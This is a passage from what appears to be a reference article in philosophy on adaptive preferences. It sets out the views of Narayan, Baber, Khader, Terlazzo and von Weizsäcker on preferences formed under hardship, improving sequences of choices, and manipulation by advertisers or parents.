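Outsiders can misuse this kind of criticism. When a woman chooses something an aid worker would not have chosen, the aid worker can easily call her preference adaptive and disregard it. Uma Narayan objected to this in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), drawing on interviews with women in a Sufi community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. The women complained that veils were uncomfortable and that seclusion had limited their education, but they also valued the standing that veiling gave them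 in the community and knew the consequences of abandoning it. Narayan describes them as bargaining with the constraints on their lives, not as dupes.

In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), Harriet Baber made a related point about Nussbaum's cases. A woman who takes the best option open to her may still prefer one she has not been offered. Suppose Vasanti ranked a safe home of her own above her marriage, and her marriage above destitution. Staying with her husband would then show only that she had no safe home to go to. Her preferences would not have adapted, and the right response would be to give her another option rather than correct what she wants.

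Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), limits the concept of adaptive preferences to those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions hostile to flourishing, and that the person would probably not have formed under better ones. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A mother who eats last so that her sons can eat well may have thought hard about her situation, and may value herself highly in other parts of her life. Khader wants outsiders to treat a suspect preference as a reason to talk to the person and ask what she is trying to achieve.

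These replies are strong when the evidence is a choice, because a choice shows only what someone prefers among the available options. They are weaker against the survey of widows, who were describing their health, not making a choice. Khader still needs an account of basic flourishing to identify which preferences are worth discussing. Her view limits what outsiders may do with their judgement about a person's good, but it doesn't derive that judgement from the person's preferences.

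### Bad for the girl, good for the woman

Even a preference produced by hardship may become important to the person who has it. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Her argument depends on transformative experiences, which can change people so much that different things become good for them.

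Imagine a girl of twelve whose family could keep her at school or marry her off young. These ratings show how strongly she would favour each life after either upbringing:

| | Household life | Life as a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| After marrying young | 6 | 3 |
| After staying at school | 2 | 9 |

At thirty, the woman who married young loves her household and has no interest in the law. Running the household is now better for her (6) than starting a legal career (3). But when she was twelve, both paths were still open. Marrying young led to a life she would rate 6, while school would have led to one she would rate 9. Acquiring the preference for household life was therefore bad for her, even though acting on it is now good for her.

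Terlazzo argues that this pattern can arise on all the main theories of well-being, including those that don't depend on preferences. The pattern also implies, sensibly, that a government can keep girls at school without telling women who married young that their lives are worthless, or pushing them out of homes they love.

The later comparison is easy because it depends only on one woman's attitudes. The earlier one uses Bykvist's method, so even a comparison made when the girl is twelve would favour early marriage if her family could raise her to rate household life 10. To avoid this result, Terlazzo would have to judge the two lives partly by something other than how strongly the girl would come to favour them. Her argument shows that the date of the comparison matters, but it doesn't establish what should be compared.

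### Improvement when preferences adapt

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), thinks adaptation can make preferences a more useful measure of welfare. Economists usually assume that preferences are fixed, and he thinks they do so because a changing preference is like a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. But someone who knew how the rod's length changed might still be able to use it.

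Earlier, von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, had noted how close his idea was to Elster's. He treats adaptation as a normal human tendency to favour whatever one has. His objects of choice are baskets of goods, and a person who keeps consuming basket $x$ eventually acquires the preferences that $x$ induces. Write $y \succ_x x$ to mean that someone with those preferences prefers $y$ to $x$. Preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets,

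$$y \succ_x x \quad\text{implies}\quad y \succ_y x$$

and the same holds when "prefers" becomes "likes at least as much". For example, if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and grown used to it.

The unmarried person in Bykvist's example breaks this rule. She always prefers the life she isn't leading, so she could keep marrying and divorcing forever. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive".

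An improving sequence is a chain of baskets in which a person prefers each one to the basket before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced. One might expect adaptive preferences to prevent such a chain from returning to its start, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this. von Weizsäcker gives the following counterexample:

| Preferences induced by | Ranking, from best to worst |
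|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

A person who has A prefers B, and still prefers B to A once she has B. She then prefers C to B and, once she has C, prefers A to C. Each of these preferences also survives the change. Every pair satisfies the definition, but three improvements have brought her back to A. Her rankings have the same pattern as those of the three lives for which Bykvist's Dominance principle gives a circular ranking.

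The theorems therefore need further conditions:

- *Theorem 1*: if preferences are adaptive, continuous, non-satiated and regular, no improving sequence is circular.
- *Theorem 2*: suppose that no improving sequence is circular, that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, and that a person on a constant budget ends up with the same basket whatever she preferred at first. Then there is a fixed function $V$ such that $V(y) > V(x)$ if and only if an improving sequence leads from $x$ to $y$. It also follows that her preferences are adaptive.

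Continuity means that tiny changes in the baskets or the preferences don't overturn a definite preference. Non-satiation means that people prefer more of every good. With two goods, regularity means that if two sets of preferences give different indifference curves through a basket, those curves meet only at that basket. With more goods, the theorem also needs a condition that lets a person replace a roundabout step with a more direct one. These versions use a simple model in which preferences depend only on the previous period's basket.

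The 2005 paper simply assumed that improving paths are not circular and called this assumption "adaptive preferences". In the summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) states the result that all improvement sequences are acyclic if and only if preferences are adaptive. The three-basket case shows why the extra conditions matter. Those conditions suit quantities of bread or wine, which can vary smoothly, much better than a choice between three separate ways of life.

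### Three ways to spend the evenings

There is a simpler condition that does work for separate options, if we can compare the strength of attitudes across a person's possible selves. Let $u_x(y)$ be the rating that someone adapted to $x$ gives to $y$. von Weizsäcker shows that improving sequences can't be circular if people rate every option most highly, or at least no lower, when they have adapted to it. Whenever someone adapted to $x$ prefers $y$, we then have

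$$u_x(x) < u_x(y) \leq u_y(y)$$

Each step raises how highly the person rates what she has once she is used to it, so no series of steps can lead back to the start.

Suppose the steward's client could also spend her evenings playing quartets with friends:

| The client | Cello practice | Quartets | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a year of practice | 8 | 8.5 | 3 |
| After a year of quartets | 6 | 8.5 | 9 |
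| After a year of company | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The condition holds because no version of the client rates an option higher than the version who has adapted to it does. After a year of practice, she would refuse to give up the cello for company, since she rates the cello 8 and company 3. But she would switch to quartets, which she rates 8.5. After a year of quartets, she would still rate them 8.5 but would switch to company, which she would now rate 9. She would then turn down both other options, so changes she prefers can lead her from the cello to company but not back.

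This way of comparing the two lives is attractive because it gives neither of her later selves authority over the other, and it passes the invariance test, since the same chains exist whichever year she has had. Von Weizsäcker adds only an "Improvement Axiom", which says that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. He considers this assumption weak, and it is for someone who moves from a small flat to a larger one. But the client who loves the cello might well object to quartets if she knew they would end in her giving up music.

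### Whether a direction of improvement measures a person's good

Bykvist's villager shows what can go wrong without the extra condition. She prefers the village even while she lives in the city, so moving back counts as an improvement, and once there she has no wish to leave. Her preferences are adaptive and don't lead to a cycle of moves, but the supposed improvement takes her from a life she liked to one she feels indifferent about.

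The condition on ratings excludes her case, because she rates village life higher while living in the city. When the condition holds, every improving step also leads to a life that scores higher by Bykvist's method, so the direction of improvement has the same weakness as that method. Suppose the steward follows the year of company with a craft club, which the client comes to rate 9.5, and then with evenings alone sorting buttons, which she comes to rate 10. If the client prefers each change when the steward offers it, sorting buttons ranks above everything she has given up.

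For people in hardship, comparing preferences before and after a change is more useful for identifying improvements than for judging losses. A villager who lost her clean water in a drought did not prefer the loss when it happened, so her later resignation doesn't make it an improvement. If she would accept a new pump now and would not give it up later, the pump is an improvement by her own preferences, even though she never thought to ask for one. But a woman who would refuse to leave a violent husband may need smaller steps. She might accept a savings account, then paid work, and only then a home of her own, so whether she ever reaches the last step depends on somebody offering her the first.

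The steward has the same power over the client. If the steward never mentions quartets, the client will stay with the cello and turn company down every time. Von Weizsäcker recognises this problem when the end point depends on a person's initial preferences. People can settle for the best option nearby when a better one lies further off, because every small change they try makes things worse. He suggests that whole countries do this too. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care. He conjectures that two of the three could reach something better, but that no democratic majority would vote for the change.

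He also thinks an advertiser can manipulate a customer by shifting her preferences at the right moment, sending her towards the worse of two resting places, where she will then be content to stay. His example is smoking, since a regular smoker may be unable to quit without help. He proposes that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior resting place they would otherwise have left. This seems right for cigarettes, but to apply it, a regulator has to know which resting place is inferior. If that means finding a chain of improvements from one to the other, the answer depends on which intermediate options the regulator considers.

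Parents control even more, because they give a child the preferences from which the first improvement starts. *Endogenous preferences*, a paper on von Weizsäcker and the economist Viktor Vanberg, criticises von Weizsäcker for concentrating on outside conditions, such as competition between those who influence people, and neglecting the inner abilities that people need for autonomy. It argues that people need the freedom to reflect critically on their preferences and surroundings, and to satisfy those preferences as they evolve. A client with these abilities could ask for quartets when the steward had offered only practice or parties, but a small child depends on the parents to choose the early steps, including the ones that teach the child to ask for something else.
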